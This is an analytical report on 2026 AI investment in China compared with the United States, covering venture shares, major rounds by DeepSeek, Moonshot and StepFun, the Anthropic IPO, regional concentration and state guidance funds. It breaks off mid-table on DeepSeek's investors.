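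This boom is hard to separate from Mythos after March. The combined value of the seven largest American technology companies rose by nearly 30% between 31 March and 15 May, according to Gu and colleagues, and Anthropic's valuation jumped to $900 billion. Mythos may have caused some of this investor enthusiasm. If so, it could have raised Chinese valuations by raising American share prices, without any decision in Beijing.

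## How China compares with the United States

AI companies take a much larger share of venture investment in the United States than in China. *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) reports that they received 86% of American venture money in the first half of 2026. The most comparable Chinese figure, also from PitchBook, is 38.1% for the period from January to 12 April. American AI companies raised about 20 times as much as Chinese ones in 2025. The gap in spending on data centres and chips is smaller, at about six times.

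### Two ratios that look alike

The 48.6% is AI's share of Chinese investment. This is very different from China's share of global AI investment, which is the money Chinese AI companies raised divided by what AI companies raised worldwide. In a small country with ten start-ups, nine of them working on AI, the first share would be very high and the second close to zero.

In 2017, China accounted for 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, the United States for 38% and all other countries for 13%, according to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. Someone who remembers the 48% figure and reads in 2026 that "almost half" of China's fundraising goes to AI could confuse the two measures and conclude that China still attracts half of the world's AI money.

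China now attracts about 5% of the world's AI funding. 杨 counted rounds of at least 100 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and found that Chinese companies raised 4.7% of the world total and American companies 91.2%. PitchBook's data give a similar share for China. Lee cites its figure of $255.5 billion for global AI venture funding in the first quarter. Chinese AI companies had raised $9.1 billion by 12 April, or 3.6% of that amount.

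PitchBook publishes yearly AI totals for both countries, so its data show how the gap grew. The Chinese amounts come from Tng and George, and the American amounts come from Stanford and colleagues.

| Year | Chinese AI companies | American AI companies | US amount as a multiple of China's | AI share of US venture money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.5 billion | $16.1 billion | 1.4 | 17% |
| 2018 | $17.9 billion | $29.9 billion | 1.7 | 20% |
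| 2021 | $23.3 billion | $121.2 billion | 5.2 | 34% |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | $70.6 billion | 9.1 | 42% |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | $115.8 billion | 10.5 | 54% |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | $209.0 billion | 19.9 | 65.5% |

China was not ahead in this data set even in 2017, so the 48% figure depends on the source, though both sources show the two countries fairly close that year. China's position has changed since then mainly because American funding grew. American AI companies raised 13 times as much in 2025 as in 2017, while Chinese AI companies raised 9% less.

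Stanford University's AI Index, which Lee also cites, shows an even wider gap for 2025. It puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China.

### AI's share of venture money in each country

PitchBook's data also allow the closest comparison of AI shares, because the same company labels the deals in both countries.

| | China | United States |
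|---|---|---|
| AI share of venture money, 2025 | 19.6% | 65.5% |
| AI share of venture money, 2026 | 38.1% (to 12 April) | 86% (to 30 June) |
| AI share of venture deals, 2025 | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| AI share of venture deals, 2026 | 16.9% (to 12 April) | 43.2% (to 30 June) |

The difference in 2026 periods does not explain the gap. In the first quarter alone, five American companies raised $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook (2026), which treats all five as AI companies. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the self-driving company Waymo and the data-software company Databricks. Their rounds made up 73% of the $267 billion that American start-ups raised that quarter, so AI's share was at least that high.

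A Chinese figure for the full half-year would be higher than 38.1%, since DeepSeek closed its round in June. IT Juzi's 48.6%, which includes that round and uses a broad definition of AI, is high for China but still far below the American share. AI's share of US venture money passed half in 2024, when it was 50.9% according to the National Venture Capital Association's yearbook (NVCA, 2026) and 54% according to the more recent data in the table above.

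AI's share of US venture money probably fell in the third quarter, as it seems to have done in China. US venture investment totalled $515.8 billion from January to September, of which 82.7%, or about $427 billion, went to AI companies (NVCA, 2026). Subtracting the first-half amounts leaves roughly $70 billion for AI in the third quarter, or about 70% of the $98.4 billion that start-ups raised.

The largest rounds raise the American share but don't account for most of it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first half, Anthropic $95 billion in two rounds and xAI $20 billion. Without these three companies, AI would still have received about 68% of US venture money.

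AI companies also made up a larger share of deals in the United States (43%) than in China (17%). Together, the shares of money and deals imply that the average AI round was about eight times the size of the average non-AI round in the United States and about three times the size in China.

The funding gap between the two countries is much smaller outside AI. In 2025, non-AI start-ups raised $110 billion in the United States and $43 billion in China, a ratio of 2.6. After adjusting for the different periods, the ratio was slightly above two in early 2026. The United States has a bigger venture market overall, but most of the gap in 2026 comes from AI.

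### Four measures of the gap

Estimates of how much money American companies have range from about six to 19 times the Chinese amount, depending on what they count.

| Measure | Period | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rounds of at least 100 million yuan | January–June 2026 | 126.2 billion yuan | 2.46 trillion yuan | about 19 |
| Venture funding for AI companies | 2023–2026 | barely a tenth of the US amount | over $380 billion | about 10 |
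| Shares and debt sold by technology companies | about two years | $217 billion | over $1.3 trillion | over 6 |
| AI capital spending | 2026 forecast | $139 billion | about $800 billion | about 6 |

杨's ratio of 19 between the American and Chinese totals for large private rounds is probably too high. The American total includes $232 billion for OpenAI in six months, but Stanford and colleagues put all the venture money OpenAI had ever raised at $181.9 billion. The $232 billion is exactly the sum of $110 billion and $122 billion. Most likely OpenAI first announced a round of $110 billion and later closed the same round at $122 billion, and the list includes both. Removing the $110 billion lowers the ratio to about 14 and raises China's share of the world total from 4.7% to about 6.5%.

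The list also seems to leave out a lot of American funding. Companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for only about $19 billion of its US total, compared with about $119 billion of PitchBook's $355.9 billion. The list's US total is close to PitchBook's mostly by chance, because the two errors nearly cancel out.

The Chinese side of the comparison still has a narrow scope on robots and chips. PitchBook's American total is about eight times IT Juzi's $45 billion for China, but IT Juzi probably labels more companies as AI than PitchBook does. Adding the second-quarter rounds of DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot, which KPMG puts at $11.9 billion together, raises PitchBook's own Chinese total to at least $21 billion and gives a ratio of at most 17. American AI companies therefore probably raised between eight and 17 times as much as Chinese ones in the half-year.

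OpenAI's $122 billion round has a huge effect on any of these ratios. The company closed it at the end of March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Huxiu. The round was larger than the total raised by all American AI companies in 2024, and larger than the roughly $94 billion that all Chinese companies raised privately in the first half of 2026, by IT Juzi's count. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) credits the record half-year to those two companies.

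The US totals include some money that was committed earlier and some that comes from the start-ups' own suppliers. Stanford and colleagues note that investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before it was announced. Huxiu attributes 87.9% of US AI venture money to corporate investors, though this figure probably counts the full value of any round they joined. Cloud companies use their investments to secure long contracts with start-ups, so part of the money comes back to them as payment for computing power. Leaving out Anthropic's $15 billion would make little difference to the ratio. The effect of the cloud contracts is harder to estimate, because the start-ups get computing power in return.

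**Venture funding since 2023.** Yap, an executive at a financing company, cites Boston Consulting Group for the ten-to-one ratio. This ratio is lower than the other start-up ratios partly because it covers 2023 and 2024, when the ratio was only nine or ten to one, according to PitchBook.

It also looks out of date. PitchBook's total for American AI was $395 billion for 2023 to 2025 and reached $751 billion by June 2026, so Boston Consulting Group's "over $380 billion" probably leaves out OpenAI's round and most of the other money from 2026. Adding the same three second-quarter rounds to PitchBook's Chinese figures gives at least $50 billion since 2023, so the updated ratio of American to Chinese funding is at most 15.

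Sunil relays Bloomberg's finding that American technology companies raised more than six times as much as Chinese ones by selling shares and debt. The figure includes many companies whose main business isn't AI. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed most to the gap. The gap is smaller than the one in private funding rounds, probably because China has large listed technology companies that can raise billions at a time, such as Alibaba and CXMT, but no start-up that raises money on anything like OpenAI's scale.

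**Capital spending** is money spent on things a company will use for years, such as data centres and the chips inside them. The gap between China and the United States is smallest here because most of the spending comes from large established companies, which can pay for it from profits and loans as well as by selling shares. Adding capital spending to the fundraising figures could count the same money twice, since a start-up may use the money it raises to rent computing power from a cloud company, which can then put that money towards a data centre.

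### What Rhodium found about AI spending

The most detailed account of how Chinese companies pay for AI is Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which the American research firm published in September 2026. It covers 13 companies in four groups:

- the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers
- Huawei and the state-owned telecoms operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
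- the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

Rhodium Group expects AI capital spending in China to rise 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and another 39% in 2027, to over 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion). American data-centre investment was on course for about $800 billion in 2026, so Chinese spending would be about 17% of that. Rhodium gives a range of 15–20%.

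The forecast seems to cover more than the 13 companies, because Rhodium names ByteDance, which isn't one of them, as the biggest contributor to the 2026 increase. Rhodium also describes all 13 as listed, although Huawei's shares don't trade on any exchange. Neither point matters much for the comparison with the United States.

Other estimates show a similar gap. Lee reports that Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest more than $70 billion in 2026, also 15–20% of the American amount. Goldman made that forecast in late 2025, and forecasts for both countries have since risen sharply. The investment firm Capital Group expects large Chinese technology companies to invest $118 billion and American ones $791 billion, or 6.7 times as much. By its figures, the ratio was about 7.5 in 2025, so the relative gap has narrowed slightly.

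Chip supply, as well as money, limits Chinese spending. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. Supply improved in 2026, as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced more and access to Nvidia's H200 chips seemed to get easier. Part of the spending gap with the United States is therefore due to the chip shortage, and Chinese companies would not have closed the gap even with as much money as their American rivals.

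### Paying for it when cash runs short

The largest companies in both countries now spend almost all the cash their businesses bring in, or more. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, the cash a company gets from its operations minus its capital spending. If it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Their capital spending in those six months was 208 billion yuan. That figure understates their AI spending because companies sometimes record advance payments elsewhere. In the second quarter, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, compared with the 59 billion it recorded as capital spending.

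The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in all of 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. As it fell, their net borrowing rose from $90 billion to $163 billion over the same periods, mainly through long-term bonds.

Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales, such as Alibaba's $10.2 billion share placement. Rhodium reports that they have not yet turned to bonds and concludes that their expansion probably depends on the state of the stock market. The American build-out depends more on bond investors and on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. A fall in share prices would therefore probably hurt AI financing more in China, while a shortage of credit would probably hurt it more in the United States.

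Rhodium doubts that the state would replace lost stock market funding, at least for model developers, because it expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips. The hyperscalers can't easily make up the difference from online shopping and advertising either, because those businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending growth has slowed.

### Why comparing equity alone is incomplete

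Suppose Alibaba and Amazon each spend $10 billion on identical data centres. Alibaba raises the money by selling new shares, and Amazon by selling bonds. A count of all equity financing would include $10 billion for AI in China and nothing for AI in the United States.

IT Juzi and PitchBook would record neither, because they track private rounds, so their totals leave out a lot of money. The five American companies borrowed $163 billion in six months, equal to 46% of what all American AI start-ups raised in the same period. Not all of it paid for AI, but the companies borrowed more mainly because the data-centre build-out had reduced their cash flow.

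Adding this borrowing to PitchBook's American total gives about $519 billion. IT Juzi's Chinese total is $45 billion, so the ratio would rise from eight to almost 12 if Chinese AI companies had borrowed nothing. But they did borrow, and about $21 billion of net borrowing would bring the ratio back to eight. That is quite possible, because they rely heavily on bank loans, according to Rhodium. Comparing only equity could therefore make the gap look either too small or too large.

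The 48.6% also covers only equity financing. Chinese manufacturers and property companies borrow far more from banks than start-ups raise from investors, so AI's share of all the money Chinese companies raise, including loans, must be much lower than half.

### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest IPO ever. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The previous record was the roughly $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

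Anthropic raised about eight times as much as CXMT did in mainland China's largest IPO of the year, and more than twice as much as all mainland and Hong Kong IPOs combined raised in the first half. Zhipu and MiniMax went public ten months before Anthropic, although ABC News calls Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public. The two Chinese companies raised about $1.2 billion between them.

The IPO doesn't change the American shares of 86% and 82.7%, because PitchBook's venture totals exclude money raised on exchanges, but it does affect a wider share that includes IPOs. SpaceX's IPO also affects that wider share, because the company merged with xAI in the first quarter and is now partly an AI company.

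The table below adds IPOs to the venture money raised through September. For other American IPOs, it uses the midpoint of J.P. Morgan's mid-year forecast of $60–70 billion for 2026, which appears in the same PitchBook-NVCA report.

| 2026, billion dollars | All companies | AI, without SpaceX | AI, with SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment, January–September | 516 | 427 | 427 |
| Anthropic's IPO | 81 | 81 | 81 |
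| SpaceX's IPO | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Other IPOs, forecast | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 737 | 508 | 583 |
| **AI share** | | **69%** | **79%** |

Including IPOs lowers AI's share in both countries. In China, the first-half share falls from 48.6% to between 36% and 42%. The American share is still nearly twice as high, though it is a rough estimate that leaves out venture rounds since September and any AI companies among the other IPOs. The American share would be higher if fewer companies listed than J.P. Morgan expected. Only 18 went public in the third quarter, according to NVCA.

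Anthropic's future share sales will not appear in the venture data. OpenAI will stay in the data longer because it has put off its own IPO until 2027, according to Huxiu.

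## How few companies and cities receive the money

Twenty companies raised about half of the money that went to Chinese AI companies in private rounds in the first half of 2026. The 48.6% figure measures the AI sector's share of the market, so it doesn't show how the money was divided among AI companies. In a market of 100 billion yuan, for example, the AI share would be 48.6% whether one AI company raised 48.6 billion or 500 raised about 97 million each.

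The 20 largest recipients in IT Juzi's half-year list of companies past the early stage raised about 156.5 billion yuan, or 51% of the AI total of 307.7 billion. DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot together raised 93 billion, or 30%, and DeepSeek alone raised about 51 billion, or 17%. The 30% is a share of the AI total, although IT Juzi gives it as a share of the whole market.

### The AI share without the largest recipients

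The table below extends the earlier calculation for DeepSeek to the other large recipients, subtracting the money they received from both the AI total and the private-market total.

| Companies left out | Money they raised (billion yuan) | AI money left | Private market left | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 307.7 | 633 | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek | 51 | 256.7 | 582 | 44% |
| DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot | 93 | 214.7 | 540 | 40% |
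| The 20 largest later-stage recipients | 156.5 | 151.2 | 476.5 | 32% |

The last row is a harsh test because it excludes the biggest fundraisers in AI but not those in other sectors. It isn't clear how much the 20 largest companies outside AI raised. If they raised a quarter of the non-AI money, excluding them too would put the AI share at 38%.

Even at 32%, AI companies' share of the money is larger than their share of the deals (22.5%). AI deals outside the top 20 companies averaged roughly 130 million yuan, compared with about 79 million for non-AI deals. So the top 20 account for most of the difference in deal size, but other AI companies also raised more per deal than companies in other sectors.

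The table also gives a rough idea of how the figure will change as these companies list. If DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot had gone public before January and every other company had raised the same amount, IT Juzi would have reported about 40%.

DealStreetAsia's data show the same pattern in deal sizes. In the second quarter, 64 rounds of at least $100 million brought in 72% of all start-up money in Greater China. AI and embodied AI companies raised just under 60% of that large-round money, or about $11.5 billion. This was about 80% of the $14.2 billion they raised in rounds of all sizes, while other start-ups got a little over 60% of their money from large rounds.

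This concentration is not unusual by international standards. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 16 companies, including DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot, received 53% of the world's venture funding in the second quarter. DeepSeek's round was 8% of China's private market in the half-year, while OpenAI's $122 billion round was 30% of the $412.7 billion that Axios (2026) reports for American venture investment.

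### DeepSeek's June round

The best confirmation of the size of DeepSeek's round is a filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that had to disclose a small indirect stake held through a private-equity fund. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports from the filing that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, so the round's investors received at most about 15% of the company.

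The largest investor in the round was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in 20 billion yuan, twice as much as Tencent, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). His contribution counts as equity financing because the company issued new shares in return. But it is poor evidence of investors' willingness to invest in AI, since Liang was funding his own laboratory. Excluding only his contribution would lower the AI share from 48.6% to 46.9%.

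All but one of the outside investors who bought into DeepSeek in June accepted unusually strict terms. According to The Decoder, they paid into a limited partnership that Liang manages, so they hold their shares indirectly and have no votes. They also can't sell for five years. The exception is the state's national AI fund, which bought shares directly. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, reports that the fund has votes and no lock-up. If DeepSeek lists in 2027, as it reportedly plans to, the other June investors will have to wait about four more years to sell.

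DeepSeek's round was large enough to cause a huge jump in a chart of monthly funding. Other AI companies raised an average of about 43 billion yuan a month in the first half. If all other companies, in and outside AI, raised their monthly average in June, DeepSeek's round more than doubled the AI total for the month, to about 94 billion yuan, and lifted AI's share of the market from 44% to about 63%. The actual June share depends on how much those other companies raised.

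The round was also the third-largest venture deal in the world that quarter, according to KPMG (2026). Only Anthropic ($65 billion) and the American company Prometheus ($12 billion) raised more.

### The rounds that followed

The three companies' fundraising in 2026 looks like this. Some amounts come from people close to the deals rather than from the companies.

| Company | Round | Amount | Valuation including the new money |
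|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | June | 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | $52 billion |
| DeepSeek | October–November | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) | $91.7 billion |
| Moonshot | January | $700 million | $10 billion |
| Moonshot | Late June | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Moonshot | July | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Moonshot | Open in August | Unknown | More than $50 billion |
| StepFun | January | $567 million | Unknown |
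| StepFun | April–June | $2.5 billion | About $10 billion |

**DeepSeek** began its second funding round in mid-July, a month after closing the first. It initially sought 50 billion yuan, then raised the target to 80 billion and later to about 100 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The round reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) calls the round the largest venture financing by any Chinese AI company.

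DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount, but the company register supports it. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* reports that a partnership with 31 new investors appeared in the register on 17 November as the owner of 17.265% of DeepSeek. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth 106 billion. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) puts Tencent's contribution at about 10 billion yuan and its share of the partnership at 9.57%, which implies a round of about 105 billion. The valuation and Tencent's 10 billion both come from press reports, so these checks show only that the numbers are consistent with each other.

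The new investors have no votes either, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Liang therefore still controls the company after raising about 136 billion yuan from other investors in two rounds.

DeepSeek's two rounds total 156.5 billion yuan, coincidentally the same amount that the 20 largest recipients, including DeepSeek, raised in the first half. If the rest of the fourth quarter matches the third, the second round's final size will put the share going to AI and robots at about 51%, slightly above the 49% that early reports implied, and DeepSeek alone will account for a fifth of all the money.

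**Moonshot** has raised smaller amounts more often. Its $2 billion second-quarter round closed in the last days of June. A delay of a few days could have moved it into the second half and lowered the 48.6% by about one percentage point. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that the next round had already started at a valuation of $31.5 billion before new money.

On 22 July, Jiang (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* that Moonshot was closing its next round at a valuation of about $30 billion. A week later, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported that the round had raised $3.5 billion, against an original target of $1–2 billion, at a valuation of US$35 billion (the title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars). Moonshot released its K3 model in July, while the round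 was open, which probably helped. The $3.5 billion is about 24 billion yuan, more than the company raised in the first half of the year.

By 5 August, Moonshot had reportedly opened another funding round at a $50 billion valuation (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*, 2026). The company intended this to be its last round before listing in Hong Kong.

**StepFun** raised more than Moonshot in the first half, although investors valued it at about half as much. Subtracting the other two companies' funding from IT Juzi's 93 billion yuan leaves about 23 billion for StepFun, compared with about 19 billion for Moonshot. Gu and colleagues report that StepFun expected a valuation of about $10 billion in its second-quarter round, so it was selling at least a fifth of its equity. Moonshot sold a tenth for its $2 billion. A company's rank by money raised therefore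 depends partly on how much of its equity it sells. StepFun had finished restructuring for a Hong Kong listing by May.

These valuations are very high compared with sales. Moonshot told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $300 million in mid-June, according to 李, so its July valuation was up to 117 times revenue. DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by September, and its second round valued it at about 92 times that. If investors become unwilling to pay such multiples, the amounts at the top of the ranking could shrink quickly, and AI's share of the market could shrink too.

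### Four cities

Companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen raised 86% of the AI money in the first half, according to IT Juzi. They raised about 265 billion yuan, while companies in the rest of the country raised 43 billion. Beijing companies alone raised 95.5 billion, or 31% of the national total.

The four cities' share depends little on the biggest companies. Without DeepSeek in Hangzhou, StepFun in Shanghai and Moonshot in Beijing, the cities still receive 80% of the remaining money. Hangzhou's total depends on a single company much more than Beijing's does. Without DeepSeek's round, Beijing's share of the national AI total would rise to 37%.

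Embodied AI has no company as dominant as DeepSeek, but its funding is also concentrated in a few places. Beijing had 81 of the 288 deals and 40.7% of the money, according to TMTPost, which used a narrower selection of IT Juzi's data. The average Beijing deal was about 230 million yuan, compared with about 130 million elsewhere. Guangdong province, which includes Shenzhen, had 71 deals, and Shanghai and its neighbours Zhejiang and Jiangsu had 117. The rest of China had only 19.

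TMTPost attributes Beijing's lead to its universities, AI researchers and industrial policy, and Guangdong's position to its hardware suppliers. Robot companies in Beijing tend to work on complete machines and the software that controls them, while those in Guangdong more often make parts such as hands and joints.

The totals assign each company's funding to the city where it has its headquarters, which is not necessarily where it spends the money. TMTPost reports that Zhifang, a robot maker from Guangdong, took state money from Changzhou and Chengdu and had to set up operations there in return. All of DeepSeek's 51 billion yuan counts towards Hangzhou, wherever the company puts its computers.

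### How many smaller companies raise money

Money is much more concentrated than deals, and hundreds of small companies are still finding investors. IT Juzi counted 626 early-stage AI deals in the first half, just over half of the 1,203 deals. It also counted 312 embodied AI deals across all stages, some of which are among the 626. In DealStreetAsia's second-quarter data, AI and embodied AI together made up 286 of 708 start-up deals, or 40%.

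In TMTPost's data on embodied AI, 226 companies closed the 288 deals, and 49 of those companies raised money at least twice in six months. If the ratio of companies to deals is the same for AI as a whole, the 1,203 deals involved about 940 companies.

Twenty companies, about 2% of the estimated 940, received 51% of all AI money. In embodied AI, 2% is about five companies, and the top five received 37%. AI as a whole is therefore more concentrated than embodied AI, but mostly because of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek is excluded, the other 19 companies received 41% of the remaining money.

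Small companies in embodied AI still get very little. The 20 best-funded took about 70% of the money, and the other 200 or so shared 12.4 billion yuan, an average of roughly 60 million each. The 73 seed and angel rounds, the first money a start-up usually raises, brought in less than 1.3 billion yuan, about 3% of the total. According to TMTPost, former executives of large technology companies or prominent academics led all the teams that got this early money.

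Tng and George report that early-stage funding for Chinese AI companies also fell, from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, and its share of all AI venture money dropped from 45% to 31%. Late-stage funding held up better, so investors were already favouring established companies before the very large rounds of 2026.

### Whether new model developers can still enter

By May 2026 the field of Chinese foundation-model start-ups had narrowed to the five best-known developers, according to Gu and colleagues. The field may be closed to newcomers, because a new developer would have to train models that compete with those of DeepSeek, which has raised about $23 billion in six months.

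Baichuan raised $688.5 million in July 2024, one of the ten largest Chinese AI deals since 2023 in Tng and George's list, but less than two years later it had fallen behind the five leaders. A new company with less money will therefore find it hard to catch up.

But investors are still funding new companies that develop other kinds of models. Some build world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, for example what happens to a cup when a robot arm pushes it. In October Peng reported on a $200 million laboratory, founded by a former ByteDance intern, that competes with World Labs, Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li's company. Peng also reported in the same digest that Hu Han, formerly a core engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan models, was raising money for his own start-up at a target valuation of several hundred million dollars.

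These amounts are far smaller than the leaders' rounds. DeepSeek's second round was nearly 80 times $200 million. World models may also need less money at this stage because no company has a long lead yet, whereas a new language-model developer would compete with five funded start-ups as well as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The new laboratories are therefore good evidence that researchers can still start model companies in China, but they do little to show that researchers could build a new language-model developer on DeepSeek's scale.

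Funding data are also a poor guide to which companies might enter the market. A list of the best-funded Chinese AI start-ups in 2024 would have left out DeepSeek, which had not yet taken outside money. The data could also miss another developer with a rich founder or parent company. But building a general-purpose language model from scratch now looks close to impossible for a team that depends on venture investors.

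## Who supplies the money: the state, technology groups and private funds

State-linked investors now provide most of the money in China's venture capital and private equity funds, more than 90% in 2025 by one count. Their share of the largest AI rounds has been much smaller. They supplied about 19% of the money DeepSeek raised in its two rounds in 2026, while technology companies supplied about 42%.

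The two figures measure different things. The 90% is a share of what investors promise to funds, which later buy shares in start-ups. But a start-up can also sell shares to a company such as Tencent, or to its own founder, without going through a fund.

### How a government guidance fund works

Governments at every level in China set up guidance funds to steer money into industries they favour. The State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025) defines them as funds that use budget money, alone or together with "social capital", and invest mainly by buying shares. The official term "social capital" covers state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors, so a guidance fund can attract plenty of it without having any private investors.

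The budget money comes from taxes and land sales, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Governments also turn assets held by state-owned companies into risk capital (Li, 2025). Wang puts total commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan across 2,178 funds at the end of 2024. Governments and their partners had promised this money but not necessarily paid it in, and some of the funds finance infrastructure, so the total is a poor measure of how much start-ups received.

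The money usually passes through several funds on its way to a company. In the national venture capital guidance fund, which Beijing launched in December 2025, it works like this:

1. The central government puts in 100 billion yuan, as described in Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025).
2. The national fund invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.
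3. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, which private venture firms typically run. They also buy some shares directly.
4. The smaller funds buy shares in start-ups.

Other investors add money at each layer. The government hopes to mobilise 1 trillion yuan eventually, with nine yuan coming from others for each yuan of its own.

Layers of funds make state ownership hard to see. Suppose a city owns 30% of a regional fund, which owns 40% of a venture fund, which owns 10% of a start-up. The city's indirect stake is 30% of 40% of 10%, or 1.2%. The start-up's share register lists the venture fund, but not the city or the regional fund.

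State money also comes with conditions. A local government often requires a fund to invest some multiple of the government's contribution in local companies. With a multiple of 1.5, a city that puts in 100 million yuan can expect 150 million to go to local companies. Kwan, in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*, argues that this requirement stops managers from choosing the best companies. Caixin reports that governments are now phasing it out and instead judging funds on criteria such as whether they attract skilled people or strengthen local supply chains.

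The industry conditions for government funds have become more formal. Under national rules from January 2026, policy alignment makes up 60% of a fund's annual evaluation, according to Caixin Global's *China Overhauls State Investment Rules in Push for Tech Efficiency* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* reports that national funds pursue core technologies, while local funds upgrade existing industries and support small technology companies.

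In a fund that combines state and private money, the state often agrees to be paid last. Suppose the state puts in 60 million yuan and private investors put in 40 million, but the fund's assets end up worth only 80 million. The private investors might get back their 40 million plus a promised return of 10 million. The state would then get 30 million, half of what it put in. This arrangement makes it safer for private investors to join at a high valuation.

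Start-ups get less forgiving treatment because most Chinese venture contracts contain redemption clauses, which let investors demand a buyback if the company misses a target. State-owned managers have a duty to preserve the value of state assets, and Kwan says that delayed IPOs often leave them little choice but to enforce these clauses. According to Wang, guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months after a missed target to demand the buyback, so an investor who waits longer can lose that right. China Daily reports that the 2026 rules do ban one practice close to lending, in which local governments build up hidden debt through loans disguised as share purchases.

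### Who owns the five leading developers

WireScreen, which traces corporate ownership, used Chinese company filings to identify the shareholders of the five best-known model developers in August 2026. Moonshot's Beijing company had 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. After tracing the funds and partnerships to their own investors, WireScreen found 18 government bodies that together held 18.1% of the company.

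The national pension reserve, the National Council for Social Security Fund, accounted for 7.4 points of the 18.1%. Shenzhen's finance bureau had 2.7%, the central government's state-asset regulator 1.3% and the city of Yangzhou 1%. WireScreen lists state enterprises (4.5%) and guidance funds (3.6%) separately and warns against adding them to the 18.1%.

These bodies probably have little say over Moonshot. A pension reserve invests to pay pensions, and an investor in a fund normally leaves the voting to the fund's manager. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8% of the company.

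| Company | Founders' stake | Government bodies' stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| StepFun | No current figure | State investors, but no current percentage |
| MiniMax | 22.7%, with control of the votes | No figure |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |

The rows are not fully comparable. The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover only the Chinese operating company, since an overseas holding company files nothing in China. Foreign and venture investors can hold their Moonshot shares overseas, so the state's stake in the whole group could be quite different from 18.1%. WireScreen gives no figure for Alibaba's stake, which press reports put anywhere from the mid-teens to 36%.

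Tencent has invested in all five companies and Alibaba in three, although both develop competing models. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. Both groups sell cloud computing, so a start-up they fund may become a customer. A stake also gives them some protection if their own models fall behind.

More state investors have backed AI companies since the start of 2026. Shanghai state funds and the insurer China Life joined StepFun's January round. Moonshot added a Beijing government AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and the telecoms operator China Mobile, according to Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*. A researcher quoted by Cheng says such investors bring computing power and data as well as money, and that China Mobile could build Moonshot's Kimi into its own services. The venture arm of Meituan, a private food-delivery company, led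 Moonshot's round.

### Who holds DeepSeek

DeepSeek's funding changed the most after WireScreen's study, because its second round brought in far more state money than the first. The table combines amounts from 郑 with details that Zhidongxi relayed from The Information.

| Investor, billion yuan | June | October–November |
|---|---|---|
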